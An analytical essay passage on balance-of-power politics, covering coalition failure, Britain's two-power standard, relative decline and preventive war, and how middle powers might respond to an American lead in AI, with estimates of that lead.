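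Some states join the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Walt treated this mainly as giving in to a threat. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) argues that states more often do it for gain, as when Italy attacked France in June 1940, after Germany had nearly won. If so, a leader that looks certain to win can attract allies, though they may leave as soon as it starts to lose.

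### How often balancing fails

If states reliably balanced against the strongest power, that power could not expect its lead to last. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and eight colleagues, examined eight earlier international systems outside modern Europe and concluded that balancing is not a universal law. States often failed to combine, or combined too late, and one power came to dominate. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, includes Assyria, Persia, Rome, India and China.

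During China's Warring States period, five states attacked Qin, the rising power in the west, in 318 BC and failed. Later coalitions did somewhat better but broke up, partly because Qin bribed ministers, offered separate deals and attacked its neighbors while befriending states farther away. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals. The last, Qi, had stood aside while the others fell, and surrendered almost without a fight.

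Eight cases cannot show how often balancing fails, and scholars chose them partly because they had good enough sources. But one well-documented failure is enough to refute a universal law. After reviewing four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon similarly concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory but might be consistent with a weaker one.

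Europe has a better record of balancing. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found frequent coalitions against the strongest land power in Europe but far fewer against the strongest sea power. At sea, greater concentrations of power went with fewer and smaller opposing coalitions, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their neighbors' territory.

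There are exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain and it lost the Thirteen Colonies. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that navies cannot occupy countries, while an army next door is frightening whatever its government wants. Which explanation is right affects whether a leading state can station armies abroad without alarming others. If its aims are enough to reassure them, it can do so as long as it behaves well, but if the armies themselves are frightening, good behavior will not be enough.

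Even where balancing works, it can take a long time. France fought off five coalitions after 1792 before the sixth defeated Napoleon in 1814. A dominant actor that plans on winning may therefore be wrong even if it wins for twenty years.

### Balancing against the United States

The United States after 1991 looked like an extreme test of whether rivals unite against the strongest state, and for a long time no coalition formed against it. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for balancing against it to be worthwhile. Geography also discouraged balancing, because every possible challenger was in or near Eurasia and had strong neighbors. A challenger that armed heavily enough to worry Washington would first alarm those neighbors, who would turn to the United States for help.

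Nuno Monteiro put more emphasis on nuclear weapons. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), he argued that a state with a secure nuclear arsenal does not need allies to survive, so it has little reason to balance against the leading state. Whether it does so anyway depends largely on whether the leading state lets its economy grow, because a rival whose economy is held back has a reason to turn its wealth into weapons. Monteiro did not think unipolarity would be peaceful, because weak states without nuclear arsenals have nobody to protect them from the leading state. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War.

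A commentary from the Hoover Institution puts more weight on circumstances. Europeans trusted a country much like their own, Russia was in turmoil, China was focused on growing richer, and neither Russia nor China was strong enough to resist. Those conditions were temporary, and according to the commentary, the balance of power has since returned.

All of these explanations fit the quiet decades after 1991, but they differ on what should have happened since. If the size of the US lead prevented balancing, then balancing should grow as the lead shrinks. China's military buildup and closer relations with Russia are at least consistent with that, but they are also consistent with Monteiro's view if China's leaders believe Washington wants to stop their economy from growing. Neither explanation supports planning as though the absence of a coalition in the 1990s were permanent.

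### Why coalitions fail

Coalitions often fail because each member would rather let another do the work. Suppose checking the dominant actor would be worth 10 to each of four rivals. Each rival that joins gives up 4 and raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Joining therefore brings a rival an expected gain of only 2.5, which is less than the 4 it gives up, so none joins, even though each would be better off by 6 if all four did.

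Alice does the same thing in the duel when she shoots into the air. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped the others would carry most of the burden of stopping Germany, and in August 1939 the Soviet Union made its own deal with Hitler. The problem is smaller when a coalition has one member whose contribution decides the outcome, because that member cannot expect the others to manage without it.

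Distance also weakens coalitions. A state's power falls as its forces move away from home, so two distant rivals may be less dangerous than one nearby. If two rivals each had a strength of 80 but could bring only half of it to the dominant actor's coast, together they would bring 80. The dominant actor loses strength in the same way when it fights near a distant rival.

Members of a coalition also fear one another. Once they have beaten the leader, the strongest of them may be the next danger, so each has a reason to hold something back and to worry about who will gain most. After defeating France, Britain and Austria quarreled with their allies Russia and Prussia over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815, before Napoleon's last attempt at power, they signed a secret treaty with France against those allies.

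### How much two rivals have to pool

All these problems reduce the share of the members' strength that a coalition can actually use. In the numerical example, two rivals at 80 have a joint strength of 160. They overtake the dominant actor when:

Share pooled × 160 > 100

So the rivals need to pool more than 62.5 percent of their strength. The required share falls as more rivals join and rises if the members are weaker.

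| Rivals that combine | Share needed if each is at 80 | Share needed if each is at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 62.5% | 100% |
| Three | 42% | 67% |
| Four | 31% | 50% |

Four states may not find it easier to pool 31 percent than two states would to pool 62.5 percent, because free riding gets worse as a coalition grows and a leader has more members to tempt away.

The rivals' strengths are still estimates. With the original standard deviation of 15 and independent errors, a given pair that pools half its strength has a 3 percent chance of exceeding the dominant actor, and a pair that pools three-quarters has a 90 percent chance. If the staff is less accurate and the standard deviation is 25, the chances are 13 and 77 percent. In both cases, a planner would learn more from knowing how well two rivals can work together than from slightly better estimates of their forces.

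Past coalitions have differed greatly in how much they pooled their strength. Germany and Japan were allies from 1940 but hardly coordinated, and Japan stayed out of Germany's war against the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States had a combined military staff and shared shipping, intelligence and weapons research. Joint exercises, common ammunition and a shared command are better evidence of pooling than treaties or summits, though a secret alliance may leave few signs.

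Rivals can also hurt the strongest power without pooling their resources. The Marathon Initiative (2022), a research group that studied how past empires dealt with several enemies, notes that rivals in different directions complicate diplomacy and military planning even when they do not conspire.

### Britain's two-power standard

In 1889 Britain adopted a planning rule to guard against a combination of rivals. Lord George Hamilton, the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that the fleet should be at least equal to those of any two other countries combined. The Naval Defence Act of that year provided £21.5 million for 70 ships, ten of them battleships. France and Russia, which had the second and third largest navies, became allies over the next five years.

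One advantage of the rule was that nobody had to predict which countries would combine or to judge their intentions, and Parliament could check it by counting ships. It also left a margin for mistakes, because it assumed that the two rivals would pool everything, and two separate navies would probably have fought less well than one navy of the same size.

A dominant actor that adopted the rule in the numerical example would need a strength of about 160, not 100. Even 160 is slightly too low, because some of the four rivals will turn out stronger than estimated, and the expected joint strength of the strongest two is about 180. To be 90 percent sure of matching one particular pair, the actor would need about 187. None of these figures would be enough if three rivals combined fully, because their joint strength would be 240.

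The cost of the rule depended on what other governments built. France and Russia built more battleships after 1889, and Britain had to begin another large program within five years. This is the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures lead others to respond. Counting ships also left out differences in their crews, guns and age. The rule did not settle whether to include a navy that Britain was unlikely to fight, such as that of the United States.

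Diplomacy was a cheaper way to meet the same danger. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, which made it much less likely that two rivals would join forces against it. By 1912, well into its relative decline, Britain had given up the two-power standard and was aiming for a 60 percent lead over Germany alone in the newest battleships. For most leaders, the rule is probably more useful for testing plans than as a target for military strength. If a plan would fail against the two most dangerous rivals together, the planner should know what is stopping them from joining forces.

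### Could weaker states combine against an AI leader?

Governments outside the United States and China now face the coalition problem in AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to one of them, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), opens with this episode. Middle powers here are countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which matter in the AI industry but do not lead it.

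Their options depend on how fast the best systems improve and how far those systems are ahead of open or cheap alternatives, a gap the three researchers call the frontier premium. These two factors give four scenarios. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group has systems that others cannot easily copy, and the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict them. The other three scenarios are Tiered Access (slow progress, large gap), Transform or Die (fast progress, small gap), and Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small gap).

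The gap between the best systems and cheap ones determines whether a coalition needs to build its own frontier models. If the gap is small, a country can use the cheap systems and has little reason to share the cost of a rival project. If it is large, countries have the most reason to combine, but the leader's advantage is also greatest. The speed of progress then determines whether they have enough time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the gap and the speed of progress are not fully independent, since enormous spending on computing power could produce both rapid progress and a growing lead.

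On computing power, the middle powers are close to Caplow's case of 100, 40 and 40, where the two weaker parties combined are still weaker than the strongest. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that the United States and China host around 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, so all other countries combined would have about a ninth as much. The council still favors a club of the European Union, India, Japan and others that would share the cost of development, partly in the hope that a new technical approach would need less computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has a more modest aim. It accepts that no middle power alone can match either leader, but argues that together they can preserve a meaningful degree of choice.

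Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, thinks a group of allied democracies could build frontier models of its own. In an interview with Tom Reed, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. The group would set up something like a private company, hire leading engineers and leave them alone. It would treat the models as governments treat warplanes, without expecting a profit. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists possible US responses, including tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing and a block on exports of Nvidia's AI chips. The members would have to threaten to withhold their contributions to chip production, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines.

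That threat may be worth more than the models. The United States leads in AI but depends on allies for parts of the supply chain, so a coalition can hurt it without matching its strength. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that this kind of leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI endangers the middle powers most. But free riding is a problem here too. A country that controls an essential part could trade that control for its own guaranteed access and leave the others with nothing.

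Tom Davidson goes further in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* He suggests that middle powers should support the United States against China in return for access to the best American AI, and be willing to supply China instead if Washington refuses. They would then be in the position of the weakest actor in Caplow's case of 100, 80 and 60, which either of the others might want as an ally. The offer to change sides would lose most of its value if the American lead grew so large that China and the middle powers together could not rival the United States.

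One critic of the plan replied that playing the two sides against each other would add chaos to an already dangerous period. Davidson points out that the middle powers' leverage shrinks as the leader pulls ahead, so a four-year project looks slow when progress is fast. An AI leader that watches only for rival models could overlook the quicker danger that the countries supplying its chips and chipmaking machines will jointly decide to stop.

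## Whether the lead will last

A dominant power can be the strongest today, with no coalition against it, and still lose its lead before its plan ends. Its planners therefore need to forecast relative strength as well as measure it. A government that fails to notice its own decline maintains commitments it can no longer meet. One that wrongly believes it is declining may give up a strong position, or start a war while it thinks it can still win.

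### Why leads erode

A country is in relative decline when its share of total power falls, which can happen even while its own power grows. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski attributed this to uneven growth. Countries industrialize at different times and grow fastest while industrializing, so a populous country that industrializes late can pass a smaller one that started early. The leader can do little to stop this, because the growth happens inside the rival's borders.

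In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that a state expands until further expansion costs more than it brings in. After that, the cost of holding its position tends to rise faster than the income that pays for it. Rivals copy its technology, allies let it pay for their defense, and its citizens want to consume more and invest less.

The historian Paul Kennedy gave the problem of costs its best-known name, "imperial overstretch," in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). A power is overstretched when it has more obligations than it could defend at the same time, which is close to what the Department of War now calls the simultaneity problem. Kennedy also argued that heavy military spending takes money from the investment that future strength depends on. That argument fits the Soviet Union, which spent up to 14 percent of its GDP on its military, better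 than it fits the United States, which was spending about 6 percent when Kennedy wrote.

Technology spreads because copying is usually cheaper than inventing. In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Michael Beckley points out that the United States once had a monopoly on precision-guided weapons, but now even the Houthis, a militia in Yemen, have them. New technology can also make an old lead worthless. In *Sea Power* (2017), Koyama, Rahman and Sng model two rival navies and find that their spending converges as ships become more powerful and more expensive. Their data on the decades before 1914 give the model only preliminary support. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that modern weapons are too complex to copy quickly, this kind of erosion would be slower today, at least for the most advanced systems.

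### When a faster-growing rival catches up

Suppose that the dominant actor, at 100, grows by 2 percent a year and one of its rivals, at 80, grows by 5 percent. The time until the rival draws level is:

Years to overtaking = ln(100 ÷ 80) ÷ ln(1.05 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 7.7

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The dominant actor has grown by about 16 percent by then, so its decline is only relative. The date is very sensitive to the growth rates, as the table shows.

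| Leader's growth per year | Rival grows 3% | Rival grows 4% | Rival grows 5% | Rival grows 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4 years | 7.6 years | 5.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 2% | 22.9 years | 11.5 years | 7.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 3% | Never | 23.1 years | 11.6 years | 7.8 years |

If the rival's economy grows by 3 percent a year instead of 5, it will overtake the dominant power fifteen years later. Few economists would claim to be able to predict a country's average growth over the next decade to within two percentage points.

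The date when the rival catches up also depends on its strength today, which the dominant actor estimates at 80, with a standard deviation of 15. If the rival is really at 95, it will catch up in less than two years, and if it is at 65, it will need almost fifteen.

The worst assumption in the calculation is probably that growth stays constant. Fast-growing countries usually slow down as they get richer. If the rival's growth starts at 5 percent and falls by half a point each year until it matches the leader's 2 percent, the rival levels off at about 89 percent of the leader's strength and never overtakes it.

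The dominant actor's chance of being first starts falling long before a rival is expected to draw level. If the other three rivals grow at the same 2 percent as the dominant actor, and the uncertainty about each rival stays in proportion to its estimated strength, that chance falls from 68 percent now to 50 percent after five years and 27 percent after ten. A planner who waits until a rival is expected to draw level before revising a fifteen-year plan will have relied on worse than even odds for more than two years.

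### Forecasts that failed

People have often made this calculation about the United States and got it wrong. Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, for decades the best-selling economics textbook, suggested in its 1961 edition that Soviet output might pass American output as early as 1984, or more likely by 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to 2002 and 2012. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and by Lind's figures its GDP had never been much more than 40 percent of America's.

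Americans had the same fear about military power. Around 1980, many American officials and experts warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles. Those who gave this warning had compared only one part of each arsenal. In 1983, a commission appointed by President Reagan played the danger down because American bombers and submarines could still have retaliated.

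By the late 1980s the worry had shifted to Japan. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, quotes a former US official who said in 1988 that the American Century was over and that Japan was emerging as a major superpower. The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that winter that the United States was at the peak of its fifth wave of "declinism" since the 1950s, but he saw signs of renewal. Zelikow counts at least two earlier waves and one or two more since 2000.

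At market exchange rates, Japan's GDP rose to a little over 70 percent of the American figure in 1995 and fell to 14 percent by 2024. Part of both the rise and the fall came from the yen, which was very strong in 1995 and very weak in 2024. At local prices, Japan's economy was only about two-fifths the size of the American one in 1990. It had been growing about one percentage point a year faster, and even if it had kept up that pace, it would have needed most of a century to catch up. The forecasters could have known they were exaggerating without foreseeing Japan's long stagnation.

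Some of the alarm also came from an unusual starting point. The United States produced an enormous share of the world's output just after 1945, when much of Europe and Japan lay in ruins. Its share then fell steeply, mostly because other countries were rebuilding, which could happen only once. Projecting that fall forward therefore exaggerated the decline to come. The American share has stayed near a quarter, at market exchange rates, for most of the time since the 1970s.

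Forecasts of American decline are sometimes right. China's GDP has passed that of the United States when adjusted for price differences between the two countries, but not at market exchange rates. In 2003, economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that China would overtake the United States at market exchange rates in 2041. A few years later they brought the date forward to 2027, and in 2022 they delayed it to about 2035.

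### Has the age of rising powers ended?

Beckley now forecasts the opposite. In *The Stagnant Order*, the lead essay of Foreign Affairs' *The New Tools of Power* (2025), he argues that no country is rising fast enough to overturn the balance of power, and that China may be the last rising power. Rising powers, in his account, were a product of the Industrial Revolution, which let wealth, population and armies grow together. Five new great powers appeared between 1850 and 1949, and only China has since. Productivity growth has slowed, most rich countries have shrinking workforces, and conquest has become harder and less profitable.

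His most striking evidence is the reversal in relative GDP. China's GDP rose from 12 percent of the American level in 2000 to 41 percent in 2010 and 70 percent in 2020, then fell to 64 percent by 2024. The GDPs of Brazil and Japan each fell by about half relative to America's during the 2010s.

These figures use market exchange rates, so they reflect changes in prices and currencies as well as in output. By official figures, China's real output grew faster than America's in every year from 2021 to 2024. China's share still fell because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices hardly moved, and because the dollar was strong. Some economists think China overstates its growth, which would help Beckley's case. But he dismisses other countries' gains before 2010 on the grounds that GDP is a crude measure, and that objection applies to the 2024 figures too.

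His demographic evidence is stronger, because most of the workers of 2050 have already been born. Over the next 25 years, he expects China to lose about 240 million working-age adults, or 24.5 percent, while the United States gains about 8 million. Even so, his figures imply that China would still have about 3.3 times as many working-age adults as the United States, down from 4.5 times now. To match American GDP, it would then need about 30 percent of American output per working-age adult, instead of the 22 percent it would need today. Aging makes Chinese growth harder, but it does not prevent China's GDP from reaching the American level.

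Beckley also assumes that AI will add only about one percentage point to annual growth, as most economists expected when he wrote. AI has advanced quickly since then. If it can replace large numbers of workers, the countries running short of workers would have the most to gain.

The essay also reports that Russia and China have increased their military spending fivefold since 2000, relative to that of the United States and its allies. This increase fits poorly with the essay's thesis. Beckley told Tufts Now that a rising power is one whose economy and military are advancing much faster than the world average. China may no longer meet the economic half of that definition, but it meets the military half. He agrees that this makes China dangerous, because he thinks rising powers that slow down "don't mellow out" but spend more on their armed forces and threaten their neighbors. A leading power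 that accepts his forecast has reason to worry less about being overtaken in the long run and more about a crisis in the next few years.

### Britain, 1895–1905

Britain was declining around 1900, and its officials had good statistics by the standards of the time. Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) describes how four parts of the government tried to work out what was happening. The title comes from the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, who told a conference in 1902 that the weary Titan was staggering under "the too vast orb of its fate."

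The debate about Britain's economy was mostly about trade figures. Chamberlain pointed to weak exports and campaigned from 1903 for tariffs that would bind the empire together. His opponents pointed to total trade, which was growing, and to rising incomes. Both sides gave less attention to productivity and new industries, where Britain was falling behind. By 1900, American mills made about twice as much steel as British ones, and German mills made about a third more. Chamberlain was right about the decline, but his remedy was unpopular, and the debate largely ended when his side lost the 1906 election.

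The British Treasury watched public spending, which was rising faster than revenue even before the expensive South African War of 1899–1902. Its officials thought taxes were close to the most the country would bear in peacetime. The standard rate of income tax peaked at about 6 percent during that war, but by 1918 it was 30 percent. Friedberg argues that the limit was political, and that Britain could have paid for more defense than its leaders believed.

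The Admiralty counted battleships, which showed whether Britain could beat the next two navies in European waters, but not whether it could still control distant seas as the United States and Japan built fleets of their own. Britain gradually brought its ships home and came to depend on the goodwill of both countries, without quite admitting that its worldwide supremacy was over. The War Office, meanwhile, worried about a Russian attack on India. As Russia extended its railways through Central Asia, soldiers kept raising their estimate of the reinforcements India would need, until it was far more than Britain's small volunteer army could send.

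These assessments were inconsistent. The Treasury wanted savings while the War Office was finding new dangers, and the Admiralty could report that its standard was intact while Chamberlain was warning of ruin. Nobody was responsible for combining the assessments until the government set up the Committee of Imperial Defence in 1902, and it had only a small staff. Friedberg concludes that the leaders recognized different parts of their decline at different speeds and adapted piecemeal, rather than calculating it coolly or ignoring it until disaster struck.

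Historians disagree about how well Britain did. MacDonald and Parent (2018), in a note on their book *Twilight of the Titans*, admire the response to the South African War, when leaders of both parties cut defense costs, closed minor bases, concentrated forces at home and made new friends abroad. Friedberg is more critical, because Britain cut its forces overseas without cutting its obligations to match, and did little about the economic causes. Both views can be right, since Britain strengthened its position for the war of 1914 but still entered it without an army large enough for a war on the continent.

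### When decline makes war tempting

A declining power can also attack while it is still ahead. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars typically begin this way, when a militarily dominant state expects a deep and unavoidable decline. He argues that in a system of several great powers, only a state clearly stronger than each of the others is likely to attack, because it may have to fight them all, though in a bipolar system even the weaker state might. On this view, a state among several rivals considers preventive war partly because it believes it is the strongest.

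Since war is destructive, the rising state should be willing to make concessions to avoid it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why this can fail even if both sides know everything about each other's strength. To keep the declining state from attacking now, the rising state would have to promise it generous terms for years to come. But the rising state will want better terms for itself once it is stronger, and if the shift in power is large and fast enough, Powell writes, it is certain to want to break the promise. The declining state foresees this, so it attacks while it is still strong.

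A simplified version of the argument gives a condition for war. Suppose the disputed prize yields the same benefit every year. The leader can fight now, or accept a deal for ten years and then face a stronger rival. The most the rival can hand over during those ten years is the whole benefit. The leader's two options are then worth:

Fighting now = (p₁ − c) × (1 + F)

Waiting = 1 + (p₂ − c) × F

Here p₁ is the leader's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance in ten years, and c is the share of the prize that war would cost it. F is the value of everything after the ten years, compared with the value of the ten years themselves. Fighting is worth more if:

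(p₁ − p₂) × F > 1 − p₁ + c

If the leader discounts the future at 5 percent a year, F is about 1.6. Against a single rival with a strength of 80, the leader has a 56 percent chance of winning now if its chance equals its share of their combined strength. With a war cost of 0.1, fighting now is worthwhile only if that chance would fall to about 21 percent in ten years, when the rival would have to be almost four times as strong as the leader. The rival growing at 5 percent a year reduces the leader's chance only to 48 percent, which leaves plenty of room for a deal.

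But a leader that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning today would prefer to fight now if it expected that chance to drop to 61 percent. The more confident a leader is about the present, the smaller the decline that makes war look attractive. Overconfidence about current strength is therefore especially dangerous when combined with pessimism about the future. The condition also leaves out the other rivals, who may join in once the leader attacks one of them.

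The condition leaves out the possibility that the rising state will limit its own future strength. States sometimes create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs to reassure others. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) examines this option and shows that a shift in power need not cause war if the two sides can bargain over the sources of that power. Such bargaining is easier over a missile program than over an economy, because no government will agree to hold back its own growth.

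Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, finds that declining states also do damage even when they haven't decided on war. They rush negotiations to settle disputes before losing power, or stop negotiating because they expect the other side to break any agreement later. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of such declines, which he calls "windows", or out of false beliefs in them. He thinks real windows are rare and that governments often exaggerate or imagine them.

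### Germany in 1914

Scholars of preventive war argue most about Germany before the First World War. Germany had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia was recovering fast from its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905. Russia had begun a large expansion of its army, due to finish in 1917, and was using French money to build railways toward the German border. The German war plan depended on defeating France in a few weeks while Russia was still assembling its troops. Faster Russian mobilization threatened to make that plan unworkable.

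Several German leaders said they would rather fight sooner than later. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, called for war "the sooner the better" at a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912. According to the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would be ready in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still more or less stand the test. On 7 July 1914, just after Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, talked with his aide Kurt Riezler about the rapid growth of Russia's military power. Riezler's diary entry about the conversation, which Zelikow quotes, also describes Austria as getting steadily weaker.

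The historian Fritz Fischer argued from the 1960s on that German leaders had wanted a war and used the crisis to start it. Copeland agrees that they chose war, but thinks they did so because they feared Russia, not because they wanted to dominate the world or quiet unrest at home. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility among all the powers and treats the German talk of preventive war as one of several similar moods in Europe. Zelikow thinks that on 7 July Bethmann was trying, without much thought, to support an ally, not planning a preventive war. He adds that Russia's recovery had also made its ministers more assertive, after they had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another.

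The documents are inconclusive. Jagow wrote his account later and said that he had rejected Moltke's idea. Scholars have questioned whether Riezler rewrote his diary entries for July 1914. In 1918 Bethmann told a politician that the war had been, in a sense, preventive, but by then he had reasons to present it as defensive. The most defensible reading is that fear of Russia made German leaders willing to risk a general war, whether or not they set out to cause one. In Powell's terms, they thought their chance of winning was tolerable but would soon be very poor.

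German planners were probably right that Russia would gain on Germany in the long run, since it had more than twice as many people, but the date was much less certain. By the usual historical estimates, the two economies were about the same size in 1913 and growing at similar rates, so the urgency came almost entirely from Russia's army program and railways. Germany could have responded to those with higher taxes, a different war plan or an attempt to draw Russia away from France. Russia collapsed in 1917, the year German planners had feared, though the strain of the war was a large part of the reason.

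### What declining powers usually do

Graham Allison's warnings about the "Thucydides trap," in which a ruling power's fear of a rising one leads to war, suggest that war is the normal outcome. Beckley cites his count of ten cases in the past 250 years, of which seven ended in war. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, reached a far more reassuring result by choosing their cases with a fixed rule. They looked for every great power since 1870 that fell at least one place in the GDP ranking and stayed there for five years or more.

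The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* summarizes a study of 18 cases in which a great power fell in rank. Depending on how strictly one defines the term, 11 to 15 of these states retrenched, meaning that they cut commitments and spending to fit their reduced relative power. States that declined faster cut more. War broke out near the time of the change in rank in only one to four cases. Over five years, the declining states raised military spending by 2.2 percent on average, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. They were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start disputes, and those with large declines signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average.

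Six of the 15 states that retrenched later recovered their rank, and none of the others did. This is weak evidence that retrenching helps, because if 15 of 18 states retrenched, only three did not. Even if those three had the same 40 percent chance of recovery as the rest, there would be a 22 percent chance that none of them recovered.

The states that retrenched may also have been in better positions to begin with. Haynes (2012), in *Decline and Devotion*, argues that declining states leave a region only when a friendly country with similar interests can take over. MacDonald and Parent's own later work, *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (2024), supports this suspicion. It lists four favorable conditions: capable allies, commitments that do not depend on one another, a military balance that favors defense, and a low rank among the great powers. States with three or four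 of these always retrenched, while those with two or fewer did so 44 to 67 percent of the time. Good allies and secure borders would help a state recover whatever policy it chose, so some of the apparent benefit of retrenching probably comes from these advantages.

MacDonald and Parent's cases are not independent either. Their book uses a revised list of 16, and *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (Defense One, 2018) notes that Britain is the declining power in six of them and Germany the rising one in eight. The result might be as much about those two countries as about decline. The article also objects that losing first place is different from dropping from third to fourth, because the strongest state gets to set the rules. The fourth of MacDonald and Parent's own conditions implies that a leader will be slower to retrench than a lesser power, because it has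 more strength in reserve.

The rule based on GDP misses some cases that contemporaries took very seriously. It records no decline for the United States or for China under Mao, and it leaves out Germany's fears before 1914. MacDonald and Parent defend GDP as an objective measure that works across countries and periods. Zelikow would rather have counted the occasions when a country seriously debated its decline, which he believes would have strengthened their conclusion. That count would certainly have included more of the frightened states that might attack.

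The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that declining powers usually fight, and retrenchment has worked at least some of the time. But the evidence does not show that a leading power that retrenches has a 40 percent chance of regaining first place.

### Telling real decline from imagined decline

Comparing populations is a quick way to test a forecast of decline. Japan had half as many people as the United States in 1988, so it could have overtaken the American economy only by producing twice as much per person, which was never likely. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American economy. Britain's decline was very hard to avoid because in 1900 it had fewer people than Germany and about half as many as the United States, and both countries already used the same technology as Britain.

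A planner should also ask where the rival's growth comes from. The Soviet Union grew by adding workers, steel and factories, and slowed when it had no more workers to add and its new factories produced less. Growth from rising productivity is more likely to last. The forecast should also give similar results at market exchange rates and at local prices, and from more than one starting year. If it holds only when the yen is strong, or only when growth is measured from the wartime destruction of 1945, it is probably wrong.

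Sudden shocks are poor evidence of decline. Sputnik convinced many Americans that they were falling behind, although the United States still had far more bombers and nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union. Success can be just as misleading, and Zelikow thinks it is often more dangerous. He points out that the United States went to war in Iraq after a surprisingly easy early victory in Afghanistan.

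Even if a dominant power is declining, the decline may not affect the contests that matter during its plan. Germany's leaders had reason to expect Russia to grow stronger, but much less reason to think Germany would be helpless by 1917. A power that justifies drastic action by predicting its own decline has to be right about when the shift will happen and how large it will be, as well as its direction.

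Rankings give late warning that a leader will be overtaken. In the numerical example, a rival that keeps growing at 5 percent reaches 87 percent of the leader's strength after three years, while one whose growth falls by half a point each year reaches 86 percent. No intelligence service could tell the two apart if its estimates had a standard deviation of 15. Yet after eight years the steady rival has passed the leader and the slowing one has stalled at 89 percent. Their growth rates differ by a full percentage point by the third year, so a planner who tracks growth and its causes is more likely to see which kind of rival it faces.

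## Judging a lead in artificial intelligence and what it would be worth

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest AI systems. The estimates made in 2026 all put the Americans ahead, by anywhere from two months to a year and a half. People disagree about what a lead of any size is worth. Some expect it to fade like earlier technological leads, while others think a lead of a few months could let one country dominate the rest.

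### Estimates of the American lead

In September 2026, President Trump put the American lead over China at "maybe a year, even a year and a half," according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. In April, an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, had put it at two to three months, down from more than a year. The essay cites no source for that figure.

Researchers usually measure the American lead by taking a Chinese model's score and looking up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, used this method and found that Chinese models trail by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

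Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. The gap is therefore smallest when measured on the day of a Chinese release.

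Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents this as the gap between China and the United States, which is not quite what Mozilla measured. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but China also has closed models, and American companies publish open ones.

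Another approach compares computing power. Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) puts American firms' share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and Chinese firms' at about 10 percent, a ratio of 7 to 1. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the shares at 75 and 15 percent for May 2025, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares only the top labs and finds a ratio of about 16 to 1, which it thinks should produce a lead of about 13 months.

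If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to a lead, IFP's figures imply 3.25 months per doubling. A fivefold advantage would then give a lead of about 7.5 months, and a sevenfold advantage about 9 months. But the conversion is very rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, while IFP's rate would make it about 11 months.

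| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | No method given | 12–18 months |
| IFP | Computing power of the top labs | 13 months, if China could not copy |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | 8 months |
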